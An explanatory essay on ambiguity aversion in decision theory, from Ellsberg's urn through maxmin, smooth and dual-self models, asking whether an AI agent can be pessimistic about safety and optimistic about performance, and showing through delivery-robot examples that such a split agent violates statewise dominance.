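# Can a Coherent AI Agent Be Ambiguity-Averse About Some Values and Not Others?

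## What does it mean to be ambiguity-averse about one value and not another?

An agent is ambiguity-averse if it dislikes options whose outcomes have unknown probabilities, and will give something up to get a similar option whose probabilities it knows.

People usually describe ambiguity aversion as a single attitude toward all unknown odds, but an agent with more than one goal might have a different attitude for each. For example, the designer of an AI system might want it to assume the worst about the harm it could do and the best about how well it could do its job. Whether one agent can have both attitudes and still be coherent depends on what "coherent" means and how the agent combines the two.

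### States, acts and expected utility

The standard vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* contains the best-known theory of rational choice under uncertainty. A state is one way the world might be, and the agent does not control which state is real. An outcome is what the agent ends up with. An act is an option, described by the outcome it gives in each possible state. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), going for a stroll without an umbrella is an act that gives a very comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable wet one if it rains.

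Utility is a number for how good an agent considers an outcome. Utilities have to show how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better, and these differences are usually measured by asking about gambles. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of a holiday in Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of one in Amsterdam. Then Bangkok's utility for that person is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

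Savage proved that anyone whose preferences over acts obey a certain list of axioms chooses as if they had a single probability for each state and a single utility for each outcome, and ranked acts by this sum:

expected utility of an act = the sum, over all states, of (probability of the state × utility of the act's outcome in that state)

This is subjective expected utility. The probabilities are subjective because they belong to the agent, and two agents may have different ones. An observer can infer them from the agent's bets. For example, someone who would rather bet on heads than on tails for the same prize presumably thinks heads is more likely.

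The most relevant of Savage's axioms here is the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two acts give the same outcome in some state, replacing that outcome with another shared outcome should not change the preference between the acts. The principle is hard to object to in the abstract.

### Ellsberg's urn

The economist Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes a case where many people do object. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion you don't know. Someone will draw one ball at random, and you choose between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

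| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People usually choose I over II and IV over III. They say they would rather know their chances, which is the reason the last column suggests.

No assignment of probabilities fits these choices. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the three colours, and let winning have utility 1 and losing utility 0. Bet I has expected utility r and bet II has b, so choosing I means that r is greater than b. Bet III has expected utility r + y and bet IV has b + y, so choosing IV means that b + y is greater than r + y. Subtracting y from both sides makes b greater than r, which contradicts the first choice. The same contradiction arises for any prize that is better than nothing. The choices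 also violate the sure-thing principle, because bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, and III and IV are the same two bets with the yellow payment raised to $100.

Risk is uncertainty with known probabilities, as in a bet on red, and ambiguity is uncertainty with unknown probabilities, as in a bet on black. Ellsberg held that ambiguity depends on the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of the agent's information, so a question on which experts disagree can be as ambiguous as an urn whose contents nobody knows.

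A set of priors formalizes these ideas. It contains all the probability distributions that the agent treats as plausible. For the urn, the natural set contains every distribution with red at 1/3 and black anywhere from 0 to 2/3. On one common definition, an event is ambiguous when its probability differs between priors. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) reviews this definition and its alternatives. On this definition, "black" is ambiguous, but "black or yellow" is not, because its probability is 2/3 under every prior.

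Now take an agent that ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over the set of priors, a rule economists call maxmin expected utility. The agent values the four bets at 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so it makes the usual choices. An agent that ranks acts by their highest expected utility values the bets at 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 2/3. It makes the opposite choice both times, and economists would call it ambiguity-loving.

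Estimates of how common ambiguity aversion is depend on how it is measured. Most experiments with Ellsberg's urns have found it, in business owners, actuaries and executives as well as in students. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve varied the proportion of red to find the point at which each subject became indifferent between the bets. The assumption that people treat the two unknown colours as equally likely predicted subjects' choices best, by a clear margin, and ambiguity aversion was only a secondary effect.

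People's attitudes to ambiguity also vary with what is at stake. Machina and Siniscalchi report a 1988 study by Kahn and Sarin in which consumers' attitudes to ambiguity differed between radio warranties, decisions about medicines and the quality of restaurant food. The study also found that people tended to fear ambiguity about a small chance of suffering a loss and to welcome it about a small chance of escaping one. So it is not unusual to have different attitudes to ambiguity in different decisions, but applying two attitudes at once to two parts of the same outcome is a further step.

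### The split agent

The split agent takes that step. Every outcome has a safety value s and a performance value p, on a common scale, so that one extra unit of performance exactly makes up for one lost unit of safety. When nothing is uncertain, the agent ranks outcomes by their total value, s + p. When something is uncertain, the agent has a set of priors and gives each act f this score:

V(f) = (lowest expected s over the set of priors) + (highest expected p over the same set)

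The agent prefers acts with higher scores. Both halves of the formula use the same set of priors, but each half can use a different prior from that set. The prior that makes an act look most dangerous may not be the one that makes it look most productive, and the rule doesn't require the agent to settle on a single prior.

If the set contains a single prior, the lowest and highest expectations are equal, and the split agent is an ordinary expected utility maximiser with utility s + p. If an act gives the same outcome in every state, its score is the total value of that outcome. The agent therefore departs from expected utility maximisation only when there is ambiguity.

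For example, suppose a delivery robot must choose between two corridors. The floor of the short corridor may be wet, and the robot knows only that the probability of this is between 20% and 60%. If the floor is dry, the short corridor gives s = 0 and p = 10. If it is wet, the robot may slide into someone and will certainly be late, so s = −10 and p = 2. The long corridor gives s = 0 and p = 3 in both cases.

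Let q be the probability of a wet floor. The expected safety of the short corridor is −10q, which is lowest at q = 0.6, where it equals −6. Its expected performance is 10 − 8q, which is highest at q = 0.2, where it equals 8.4. The short corridor therefore scores −6 + 8.4 = 2.4. The long corridor scores 3, so the robot takes the long corridor. The robot used a 60% chance of a wet floor to evaluate safety and a 20% chance to evaluate performance.

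The score is quite moderate, though using two different priors to compute it may look like a plain contradiction. The expected total value of the short corridor is 10 − 18q, which runs from −0.8 to 6.4 over the plausible range of q, and the score, V = 2.4, lies between those values. V always lies within the range of expected total values. Under the prior that is best for performance, expected safety is at least the minimum in the formula, so expected total value is at least V. Under the prior that is worst for safety, expected performance is at most the maximum in the formula, so expected total value is at most V.

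So as long as the set of priors has no gaps, for each act there is a single prior that reproduces its score exactly. For the short corridor, it is the prior with q at about 42%. Nobody could tell the split agent from an ordinary one by looking at one act at a time. Any problem must come from comparisons between acts, because the prior that reproduces the score can change from one act to the next.

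### Three things it is easy to confuse with the split

A robot that is careful about safety may be careful for reasons that have nothing to do with ambiguity. Ellsberg's urn is a good instrument for separating them. Let the prize be 9 units of safety in one version and 9 units of performance in the other, with everything else at zero. The split agent's scores are these:

| Bet | Prize is 9 units of safety | Prize is 9 units of performance |
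|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | 3 |
| Black | 0 | 6 |
| Red or yellow | 3 | 9 |
| Black or yellow | 6 | 6 |

The agent makes the usual choices when the prize is safety, preferring a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". It reverses both preferences when the prize is performance.

An agent that merely cares more about safety, for example one that counts each unit of safety double and maximises the expectation of 2s + p, behaves differently from the split agent even when nothing is uncertain. Offered a choice between 4 units of safety and 6 units of performance, it takes the safety, while the split agent takes the performance. Doubling the value of a prize also cannot produce the usual choices in the urn because, as already explained, no prize of any size can.

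Another possibility is a sharply curved utility for safety, so that each further unit is worth less than the one before. An agent with this utility is risk-averse, so it prefers 5 units of safety for certain to a fair coin toss for 10 units or none. The split agent is indifferent between these, since every prior gives the coin an even chance and the expected safety is 5 either way. The urn bets have only two possible outcomes, winning and losing, so the curve changes only the value of the prize. The curved agent therefore cannot make the usual choices in the urn case, while the split agent does.

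In practice, a difference in beliefs seems the most likely thing to be mistaken for a difference in ambiguity aversion. If the robot's owners have years of records on delivery times and almost none on collisions, a sensible agent would have a narrow range of probabilities for the facts that matter to performance and a wide one for the facts that matter to safety. If it then assumed the worst case about everything, it would look particularly cautious about safety, even though its attitude to ambiguity was the same for both values. Changing only the prize while holding the evidence fixed, as in the table, can reveal a real difference in attitude. The same draw from the same urn settles both versions of the bet, so a difference in what the agent knows cannot explain why it wants black in one and red in the other.

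### What counts as coherent

A coherent agent should first be able to rank its options completely and transitively. The ranking is complete if, for any two acts, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if, whenever B is at least as good as A and C is at least as good as B, C is at least as good as A. The split agent meets both conditions because its rule assigns each act a number and ranks acts by those numbers.

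The traditional reason for wanting transitivity is that an agent with intransitive preferences can suffer a sure loss. Suppose an agent finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, it will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A, ending with what it started with, less the payment. Philosophers call this a money pump. An agent is free from sure loss if no series of trades, each acceptable to it at the time, is certain to leave it worse off. A transitive ranking prevents this money pump, though an agent whose preferences change along the way may still be vulnerable to others.

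Statewise dominance is the requirement never to prefer an act whose outcome is worse in every state. For the split agent, "worse" means lower in total value, because that is how it ranks outcomes when nothing is uncertain. An agent that judges each act by its worst-case expected total value meets this requirement. If one act is better in every state, its expected utility is higher under every prior, so its lowest expected utility is higher too. This argument fails when the score is the sum of two expected values taken under different priors, and the split agent does violate the requirement.

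The remaining two tests apply when the agent learns things and chooses more than once. Dynamic consistency means that the agent still prefers what it planned to do when the time comes to do it. In one common formulation, if an agent would prefer f to g whether it learned that an event happened or that it did not, then it should prefer f to g now. Consequentialism, which has a different meaning in moral philosophy, here means choosing at each point by considering only what can still happen. A consequentialist who has learned that the ball is not yellow ignores what a yellow ball would have paid.

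Theorists disagree about which of these an agent must pass to be rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many hold that rationality does not require completeness, because it constrains the judgements an agent has but the agent need not have a judgement about everything. Some philosophers reject transitivity for options that differ in several respects at once. Machina and Siniscalchi describe one school that gives up consequentialism to preserve dynamic consistency, keeping the agent to its plans by letting it take account of prizes it can no longer win.

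The longest dispute is over the sure-thing principle. Howard Raiffa, an early defender of the axioms, challenged people who make the usual choices in the urn. They prefer I to II and IV to III, so presumably they would rather toss a fair coin for I or IV than for II or III. But whichever colour is drawn, both packages give an even chance of $100. "Something must give!" he wrote. The maxmin agent rejects the presumption. It is indifferent between the two packages because the coin toss has removed the ambiguity from both, and it denies that preferring each part obliges it to prefer the mixture.

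Ellsberg reported that a number of reasonable people kept their choices even after seeing the conflict with the axioms and thinking it over, and that Savage himself was among them when last tested.

A more recent defence is that following the axioms has its own drawback. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) imagine a health official deciding whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine prevents some deaths and causes others, and nobody knows the probabilities. To obey Savage's axioms, the official would have to pick some probabilities and act as if they were well founded. The three authors think this is less rational than admitting ignorance and planning for the worst case. They concede that the worst-case rule breaks an axiom that also looks highly rational, and conclude that there may be no perfectly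 rational choice in such a case.

Klaus Nehring is more critical. He agrees with an earlier critique by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the literature had not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational responses to ambiguity, and he calls ambiguity aversion only "semi-rational".

If Nehring is right, every ambiguity-averse agent has a fault, so that fault doesn't count against the split agent in particular. It is more useful to compare the split agent with one that has the same set of priors but takes the worst case about total value. Both violate the sure-thing principle, so that violation is no evidence against having two attitudes. But the uniformly pessimistic agent satisfies statewise dominance and the split agent does not. Ellsberg, who was ready to give up the sure-thing principle, called the rejection of dominated acts "noncontroversial".

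## How do the main theories represent ambiguity aversion?

The uniformly pessimistic agent adds up safety and performance before it looks for the worst case, and the main theories of ambiguity aversion all work in this order. They assign each outcome a single utility, which for an agent with safety and performance goals is total value. An act then becomes a list of utilities, one per state, and the theories differ in how they turn that list into a score.

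### Maxmin expected utility

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) derives the rule of ranking acts by their lowest expected utility from a short list of axioms. The paper appeared in a journal in 1989, and most later theories start from it.

In their framework, an act gives a lottery with known probabilities in each state, and an ordinary outcome counts as a lottery with one possible result. Acts can therefore be mixed. In each state, the mixture αf + (1−α)g gives f's lottery with probability α and g's lottery with probability 1−α. In Ellsberg's urn, a half-and-half mixture of a bet on black and a bet on yellow gives a 50% chance of the prize if the ball is black or yellow, and nothing if it is red.

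In the axioms below, f ≽ g means that f is at least as good as g, f ≻ g means that f is better than g, and f ~ g means that the agent is indifferent between them. The weight α is strictly between 0 and 1, and a constant act gives the same lottery in every state.

| Axiom | Content |
|---|---|
| Weak order | The ranking is complete and transitive. |
| Certainty-independence | f ≻ g if and only if αf + (1−α)h ≻ αg + (1−α)h, for every constant act h. |
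| Continuity | If f ≻ g ≻ h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture is worse. |
| Monotonicity | If f(s) ≽ g(s) in every state s, then f ≽ g. |
| Uncertainty aversion | If f ~ g, then αf + (1−α)g ≽ f. |
| Non-degeneracy | f ≻ g for at least one pair of acts. |

Expected utility theory has a stronger version of certainty-independence, in which h can be any act. Suppose an agent is indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow, and let h be the bet on yellow. Mixing the bet on yellow with itself changes nothing, so the stronger axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between that bet and a half-and-half mixture of the two bets. But the mixture wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains, while the bet on yellow could have any chance of winning from 0 to 2/3. An agent who dislikes unknown odds will prefer the mixture.

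Mixing the two bets is a hedge, because an urn that is bad for one is good for the other. A constant act pays the same in every state, so it can't offset the variation in another act. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only for mixtures with constant acts. They add that people can picture these mixtures more easily than mixtures with arbitrary acts, and so are less likely to reverse their preferences after such mixing. Their uncertainty aversion axiom adds a taste for hedging by requiring that the agent find a mixture of two equally good acts at least as good as either one.

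According to the theorem, an agent satisfies the first five axioms if and only if there are a utility function u and a set of priors C such that it ranks acts by this score:

score of f = the minimum, over all priors P in C, of the expected utility of f under P

The utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. If the agent also satisfies non-degeneracy, only one closed, convex set can be C. An observer could therefore work out the set of priors from the agent's choices, much as Savage's theorem lets an observer work out a single prior.

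The proof shows where the minimum comes from. Among constant acts, certainty-independence is the ordinary independence axiom, so the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gives a utility function. Every act is as good as some constant act, and the utility of that constant act is the act's score. By monotonicity, two acts with the same utility in every state must have the same score, so the score is a function I of the list of the act's utilities in each state.

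Certainty-independence implies that adding a constant to every utility in a list a adds the same constant to its score I(a), and that doubling every utility doubles the score. Uncertainty aversion implies that I(a + b) is at least I(a) + I(b) for any two lists a and b. In the urn, the bets on black and on yellow each score 0, but the bet on "black or yellow", whose list is the sum of theirs, scores 2/3.

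A function with these properties is concave, so its graph is shaped like a dome. At any point on the dome, you can lay a flat sheet that touches it there and lies on or above it everywhere else. Each sheet corresponds to a set of weights on the states. The weights can't be negative, because of monotonicity, and they add up to 1, because raising every utility by some amount raises the score by the same amount. The weights therefore form a probability distribution, and the sheet's height above a list of utilities is the list's expected utility under that distribution. At every list, a sheet touches the dome and no sheet passes below it, so the score is the lowest of these expected utilities.

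The step of the proof that uses monotonicity removes the distinction between safety and performance. The split agent scored a bet on black at 0 when the prize was 9 units of safety and at 6 when it was 9 units of performance. These two bets have the same total value in every state, so the function I has the same list as input for both and must return the same number. A value-specific attitude would need a function of two lists, one for safety and one for performance, and an agent with such a function could not satisfy monotonicity as it stands.

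### The best case, and mixtures of best and worst

Reversing the uncertainty aversion axiom, so that mixing two equally good acts never makes the agent better off, changes the scoring function from concave to convex. An act's score is then its highest expected utility over the set of priors.

A popular compromise, usually called α-maxmin, gives a fixed weight to each extreme:

score of f = w × (lowest expected utility) + (1−w) × (highest expected utility)

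The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures pessimism. With w = 3/4, the bet on black scores 1/6 and "red or yellow" scores 1/2, so the agent still makes the usual choices. With w = 1/2, the agent values every bet in the urn as though black and yellow were equally likely.

This rule resembles the split agent's, since both add a worst case to a best case. For the delivery robot's short corridor, where expected total value runs from −0.8 to 6.4, a weight of 5/9 gives the split agent's score of 2.4. But no fixed weight reproduces the split agent's scores for the bet on black, which require w = 1 if the prize is safety and w = 0 if it is performance. This is because α-maxmin uses the worst and best cases of total value, not of safety and performance separately.

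### The smooth ambiguity model

A maxmin agent with a larger set of priors is more cautious, and its choices don't reveal whether it knows less or dislikes ambiguity more. One can stipulate that the set contains exactly the distributions that fit the agent's information, but then every maxmin agent has the same extreme attitude. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, make this complaint and propose a model with separate ingredients for belief and attitude:

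V(f) = the sum, over all priors π, of μ(π) × φ(expected utility of f under π)

Here μ is a second-order belief, which gives each prior a probability of being the right one. The curve φ represents the agent's attitude to not knowing which prior is right. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as expected utility rises, the agent dislikes variation in expected utility across priors and is ambiguity-averse. If φ is a straight line, the agent averages the priors into one and maximises expected utility. If φ is convex, so that it steepens, the agent is ambiguity-loving.

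Three assumptions yield the formula. The agent maximises expected utility when it chooses between lotteries with known probabilities, which determines u. It also maximises expected utility when it bets on which prior is right, which determines μ and a second utility function, v. Finally, it treats any act as a bet on priors that pays, under each prior, the sure amount the act would be worth if that prior were right. The curve φ converts u into v, so a concave φ means that the agent is more risk-averse about which prior is right than about lotteries. Klibanoff and colleagues imagine someone who sees a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed, knows that this figure is much less certain than a 20% chance in a lottery, and so acts more carefully.

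Take Ellsberg's urn with three equally likely priors, under which the chance of black is 0, 1/3 or 2/3, and let φ be the square root. The bet on black gets (√0 + √(1/3) + √(2/3)) / 3, which is about 0.465. A bet with a known chance of 0.465², or about 22%, would get the same score. The bet on red has a known chance of 33%, so the agent prefers it. Converting every score into an equally good known chance of winning makes the rules comparable:

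| Rule | Red | Black | Red or yellow | Black or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, priors averaged | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Lowest expected utility (maxmin) | 33% | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| α-maxmin with w = 3/4 | 33% | 17% | 50% | 67% |
| Smooth, square-root φ | 33% | 22% | 64% | 67% |
| Highest expected utility | 33% | 67% | 100% | 67% |

The smooth agent makes the usual choices, but would give up much less than the maxmin agent to avoid ambiguity. A more sharply curved φ makes it more cautious. With φ(x) = −e^(−ax)/a, aversion increases with a. The bet on black is worth the same to the agent as a known 30% chance of winning when a is 1, an 11% chance when a is 10, and a 1% chance when a is 100. As a grows, the worst prior comes to dominate the sum. In the published version of the paper, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) therefore describe maxmin as the limiting case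 of infinite ambiguity aversion.

The curve φ applies to expected utility, which for the robot is expected total value. A prior under which the robot is fast and dangerous can give the same total as one under which it is slow and safe, and φ then gives both priors the same value. A value-specific attitude would need one curve for expected safety and another for expected performance. The agent would also have to undo each curve before adding the results. Suppose it used a square root for safety and a square for performance, and added the results without undoing the curves. Then 4 units of safety would count as 2, and 2 units of performance would count as 4, so the agent would choose 2 units of performance over 4 units of safety even when nothing was uncertain.

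### Can the smooth model really separate belief from attitude?

The split agent has one set of beliefs and two attitudes to ambiguity, so it matters whether a model lets attitudes vary independently of beliefs. Epstein (2010) argued in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference* that the smooth model does not allow this.

Epstein imagines two urns, a label urn and a colour urn, with three balls each. In the label urn, one ball is marked r and the others are marked b or g in an unknown proportion. A draw from it decides what goes in the colour urn. If the label is r, the colour urn gets one red, one blue and one green ball. If it is b, the colour urn gets one red ball and two blue ones, and if it is g, one red ball and two green ones. People can bet on the label or on the colour of a ball drawn from the colour urn.

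Both bets resemble Ellsberg's, so someone averse to ambiguity should prefer r to b and red to blue. But if the three colours are the states, the label determines which prior is right, and the smooth model assumes that people evaluate bets on priors by expected utility. It therefore allows the usual choices for colours but not for labels. Epstein thinks that if there is any difference, people should be more averse to ambiguity about labels, because nobody knows anything about the split between b and g, while the construction guarantees blue and green a chance of at least 1/9 each.

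A variation of the example challenges the separation directly. Suppose the label urn holds 90 balls, 30 of them marked r, and the person then learns that at least 20 are marked b and at least 20 are marked g. A bet on blue should now look better because it is less ambiguous. But by symmetry, μ gives each label a probability of 1/3 both before and after the news. The model can represent the improvement only by changing φ, which was supposed to describe the person and not the situation. Epstein concludes that researchers are not justified in measuring φ with laboratory urns and then using it to explain behaviour in financial markets.

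In another variation, the agent learns the exact composition of the label urn, and it matches μ. The formula stays the same, so the agent still avoids blue even though it can now calculate every probability. Epstein regards this as a mistake about known probabilities and sees no ambiguity left for the agent to dislike.

In *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012) reply that Epstein's states leave out part of what the agent knows. If a state specifies only a colour, "a third of the labels are r" is not an event, so the agent cannot take it into account. Their own states are pairs of a label and a colour. They also put six balls in the label urn, two of them marked r, so five compositions are possible. Each composition gives a different prior, and μ is now a belief about the composition.

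| Other four labels | Chance of label b | Chance of blue |
|---|---|---|
| 4 b, 0 g | 2/3 | 5/9 |
| 3 b, 1 g | 1/2 | 4/9 |
| 2 b, 2 g | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 b, 3 g | 1/6 | 2/9 |
| 0 b, 4 g | 0 | 1/9 |

With equal weights on the five rows and a square-root φ, the bet on label b is worth the same as a known chance of about 25%, and the bet on blue about 31%. Label r and red are both worth 33%. The agent therefore makes the usual choices with both urns, and its aversion is stronger for labels, as Epstein wanted. If it learns that the label urn contains at least one b and one g, it drops the top and bottom rows, which changes only μ and raises the value of the bet on blue to 32.7%. If it learns the exact composition, a single row remains and the agent maximises expected utility, so it handles known probabilities correctly.

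Epstein had partly anticipated this answer. He objected that if theorists may always enlarge the state space, they can protect their assumption about bets on priors from any evidence, especially when the label urn exists only in someone's mind. Klibanoff and colleagues respond that experimenters can test the assumption with real pairs of urns. They also say that the choice of states should follow from the information people have, which the modeller knows before seeing any results.

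The reply seems to succeed for the label urn, since it produces every preference Epstein asked for with a single φ. But Epstein's argument shows that φ has no fixed meaning until someone has described the states in enough detail, and that choices between ordinary acts alone don't determine it. This is less of a problem for a designer who specifies the states, the priors and φ than for an economist trying to infer them.

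Epstein's other thought experiment describes a combination of preferences that the maxmin theory allows. Epstein proved that the smooth model with a concave φ does not allow it. Two people who have never been in contact each fill an urn with 50 balls, red or blue. Epstein expects an ambiguity-averse person to be indifferent between a bet on red from urn 1, a bet on red from urn 2, and a half-and-half mixture of the two, because neither bet hedges the other. The same person should strictly prefer a half-and-half mixture of bets on red and blue from urn 1, which guarantees an even chance of winning, to a half-and-half mixture of bets on red from urn 2 and blue from urn 1.

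Klibanoff and colleagues accept the proof but reject the indifference, because mixing bets on both urns halves the agent's exposure to each unknown proportion, much as an investor reduces risk by spreading money over independent investments. Suppose each urn is either all red or all blue, with the four combinations equally likely. Under the smooth model with a square-root φ, a bet on one urn is worth as much as a known 25% chance of winning, and the mixture is worth as much as a 36% chance. Under maxmin, both are worth 0. Klibanoff and colleagues also prove that α-maxmin agents are indifferent in the two-urn case, whatever weight they give the worst outcome. They cite a 2011 experiment by Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji that found an association between ambiguity aversion and a preference for the mixture. This is some evidence for the smooth model, though Mukerji is one of the model's inventors.

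### Optimism and pessimism in one preference

An agent can also be averse to ambiguity in some decisions and attracted to it in others. *Dual-Self Representations of Ambiguity Preferences* (Chandrasekher, Frick and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments with an urn containing balls of up to ten colours in unknown proportions. Most people prefer a known 50% chance of winning to a bet on five of the colours, but many also prefer a bet on a single colour to a known 10% chance.

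Their model, dual-self expected utility, represents such an agent as a game between two imaginary players. The agent has a collection of sets of priors. For each act, Optimism picks a set from the collection, trying to make the act's expected utility as high as possible, and Pessimism then picks a prior from that set, trying to make it as low as possible:

score of f = the maximum, over sets P in the collection, of the minimum expected utility of f over the priors in P

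If the collection contains only one set, Optimism has no choice to make and the result is maxmin. The agent uses the best-case prior if every set contains only one prior, since Pessimism then has nothing to choose. In α-maxmin, each player picks a prior and the agent uses their weighted average. If Pessimism's prior has weight w = 0.7 and every distribution over the ten colours is treated as plausible, any bet on some but not all of the colours scores 0.3. That is worse than a known 50% chance and better than a known 10% chance, so it fits both experimental findings.

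The overlap between the sets determines how ambiguity-averse the agent is. If every set contains all the priors that matter, Pessimism can always choose the worst one, and the agent likes every hedge. If the sets have only some priors in common, even just one, the agent is still sure to like complete hedges, which remove all the ambiguity, but it may reject partial ones. If no prior is common to all the sets, it may sometimes reject even complete hedges.

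An agent with this kind of preference can also be pessimistic about some events and optimistic about others. Chandrasekher and colleagues give the example of an investor who welcomes ambiguity about the domestic stock market and dislikes it about a foreign one. Suppose Pessimism chooses among all priors that give the domestic market an even chance of rising, Optimism chooses among all priors that give the foreign market an even chance, and the agent averages the two resulting expected utilities. A bet that the domestic market will rise and a bet that it will fall are then worth 0.75 each, while the corresponding foreign bets are worth 0.25 each. An α-maxmin agent can't have these preferences, because its weight makes it averse to all ambiguous events or to none.

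The investor's rule looks very much like the split agent's:

investor: ½ × (lowest expected u over one set) + ½ × (highest expected u over another set)

split agent: (lowest expected s over the set of priors) + (highest expected p over the same set)

The investor has two sets of priors and one utility, while the split agent has one set of priors and two values. The investor's attitude depends on which events decide the bet, so a bet gets the same score whether the prize is a safety prize or an equally good performance prize. Making the attitude depend on the value at stake would require replacing u with s in the pessimistic term and with p in the optimistic term.

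That replacement conflicts with exactly one of the axioms for a dual-self representation, monotonicity. Chandrasekher and colleagues proved that an agent has such a representation if and only if it satisfies all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms other than uncertainty aversion. The split agent satisfies the rest of these axioms. Its ranking is complete and transitive, its scores change continuously as it mixes acts, and it isn't indifferent between everything. It also satisfies certainty-independence, because mixing with a constant act changes the lowest expected safety and the highest expected performance in the same simple way under every prior.

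The split agent falls outside the dual-self class, even though every score it gives lies between the lowest and highest expected total value. Any such score is a mixture of the worst and best case, with a weight that can vary from act to act. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci showed in 2004 that every preference in the dual-self class also has this form. But they pointed out that some preferences of this form are not in the class, because weights that vary freely can break monotonicity. The split agent's weights break it because they depend on how each outcome divides into safety and performance.

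In *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes*, Fabbri, Principi and Stanca (2024) show that certainty-independence forces an agent's ambiguity aversion to stay the same as the agent becomes better off. But in a 2019 experiment by Baillon and Placido, about 40% of subjects became less averse as they became better off, and about another 40% stayed constant. Fabbri and colleagues therefore require certainty-independence only for lotteries with known probabilities, which lets an agent's attitude to ambiguity vary with its level of utility. They keep monotonicity and a single utility for each outcome. This doesn't help the split agent, which already satisfied certainty-independence.

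## What goes wrong when the two evaluations are added?

The split agent can violate statewise dominance with only two acts and two states. Suppose a delivery robot works on a floor that is dry in state A and wet in state B, and knows only that the probability of A is between 0.2 and 0.8. Under act f, the robot drives at the same speed on either floor, so its performance is constant but its safety depends on the floor. Under act g, it slows down on a wet floor, so its safety is constant but its performance varies.

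| Act | Safety in A | Safety in B | Performance in A | Performance in B | Total in A | Total in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| g | 5 | 5 | 9 | −1 | 14 | 4 |

f is better than g by 1 whatever the floor is like. But f's expected safety is lowest, at 2, when A has probability 0.2, so the split agent scores f at 2 + 5 = 7. g's expected performance is highest when A has probability 0.8, at 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 1 = 7, so the split agent scores g at 5 + 7 = 12 and picks it over f.

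An agent with a single attitude toward total value picks f. If q is the probability of A, the expected total value is 5 + 10q for f and 4 + 10q for g, so f is higher by 1 under every prior. A pessimist picks f by comparing 7 with 6, and an optimist does so by comparing 13 with 12. An agent who uses the α-maxmin or smooth model also picks f.

The prior that reproduces the split agent's score differs between the two acts. For f, the prior is q = 0.2 because all of f's variation is in safety, and for g it is q = 0.8 because all of g's variation is in performance. In effect, the agent compares f on a floor that is probably wet with g on a floor that is probably dry.

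The agent can lose much more than 1 unit through this mistake. Both acts contain a swing of 10 units between a dry floor and a wet one. The split agent values this swing at 2 when it is in safety and at 8 when it is in performance, so it will give up any amount less than 6 units of total value, in every state, to move the swing from safety to performance. The limit of 6 is the size of the swing (10) times the width of the probability range (0.6). It shrinks as the agent learns more about the floor and reaches zero when only one prior is left.

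The agent's own ranking of outcomes already includes the value of safety, so a designer's wish for a cautious robot doesn't justify giving up performance to make safety certain in this way. On a wet floor, f gives no safety and 5 units of performance, while g gives 5 units of safety and −1 of performance, and the agent ranks f's outcome higher. A designer who disagrees with that ranking should change the values assigned to the outcomes.

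### Pessimism about both values

The problem also arises when the agent is pessimistic about both values. A third act, h, has safety 10 and performance 0 in A, and safety 0 and performance 10 in B. Its total value is 10 in both states, but an agent that is pessimistic about each value separately scores it at 2 + 2 = 4. The agent would therefore prefer a guaranteed 5 units of safety and 4 of performance to h, even though they total only 9. It would also prefer any other guaranteed amounts of safety and performance that total more than 4.

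In h, the two values hedge each other, but the agent misses the hedge because it evaluates them separately, assuming the floor is probably wet when it evaluates safety and probably dry when it evaluates performance.

| Act | Pessimistic about total value | Optimistic about total value | Pessimistic about each value separately | Split agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 7 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| g | 6 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
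| h | 10 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Sure total of 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The agent in the fourth column ranks f and g correctly but goes wrong on h. The split agent misranks f and g but gets h right, because the prior that is worst for safety in h is also the best for performance, so both halves of its formula use the same prior. An agent that is optimistic about each value separately also goes wrong on h, since it scores h at 8 + 8 = 16 and prefers it to a sure total of 15.

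### Adding first or evaluating first

People who design products and processes face the same choice of order. Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2024), in *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation*, call the two steps "robustify" and "scalarise". Robustifying replaces an uncertain value with a figure that allows for the uncertainty, such as its worst case. Scalarising combines several objectives into one number. Their framework lets a designer robustify first, with a different attitude to uncertainty for each objective, as the split agent does.

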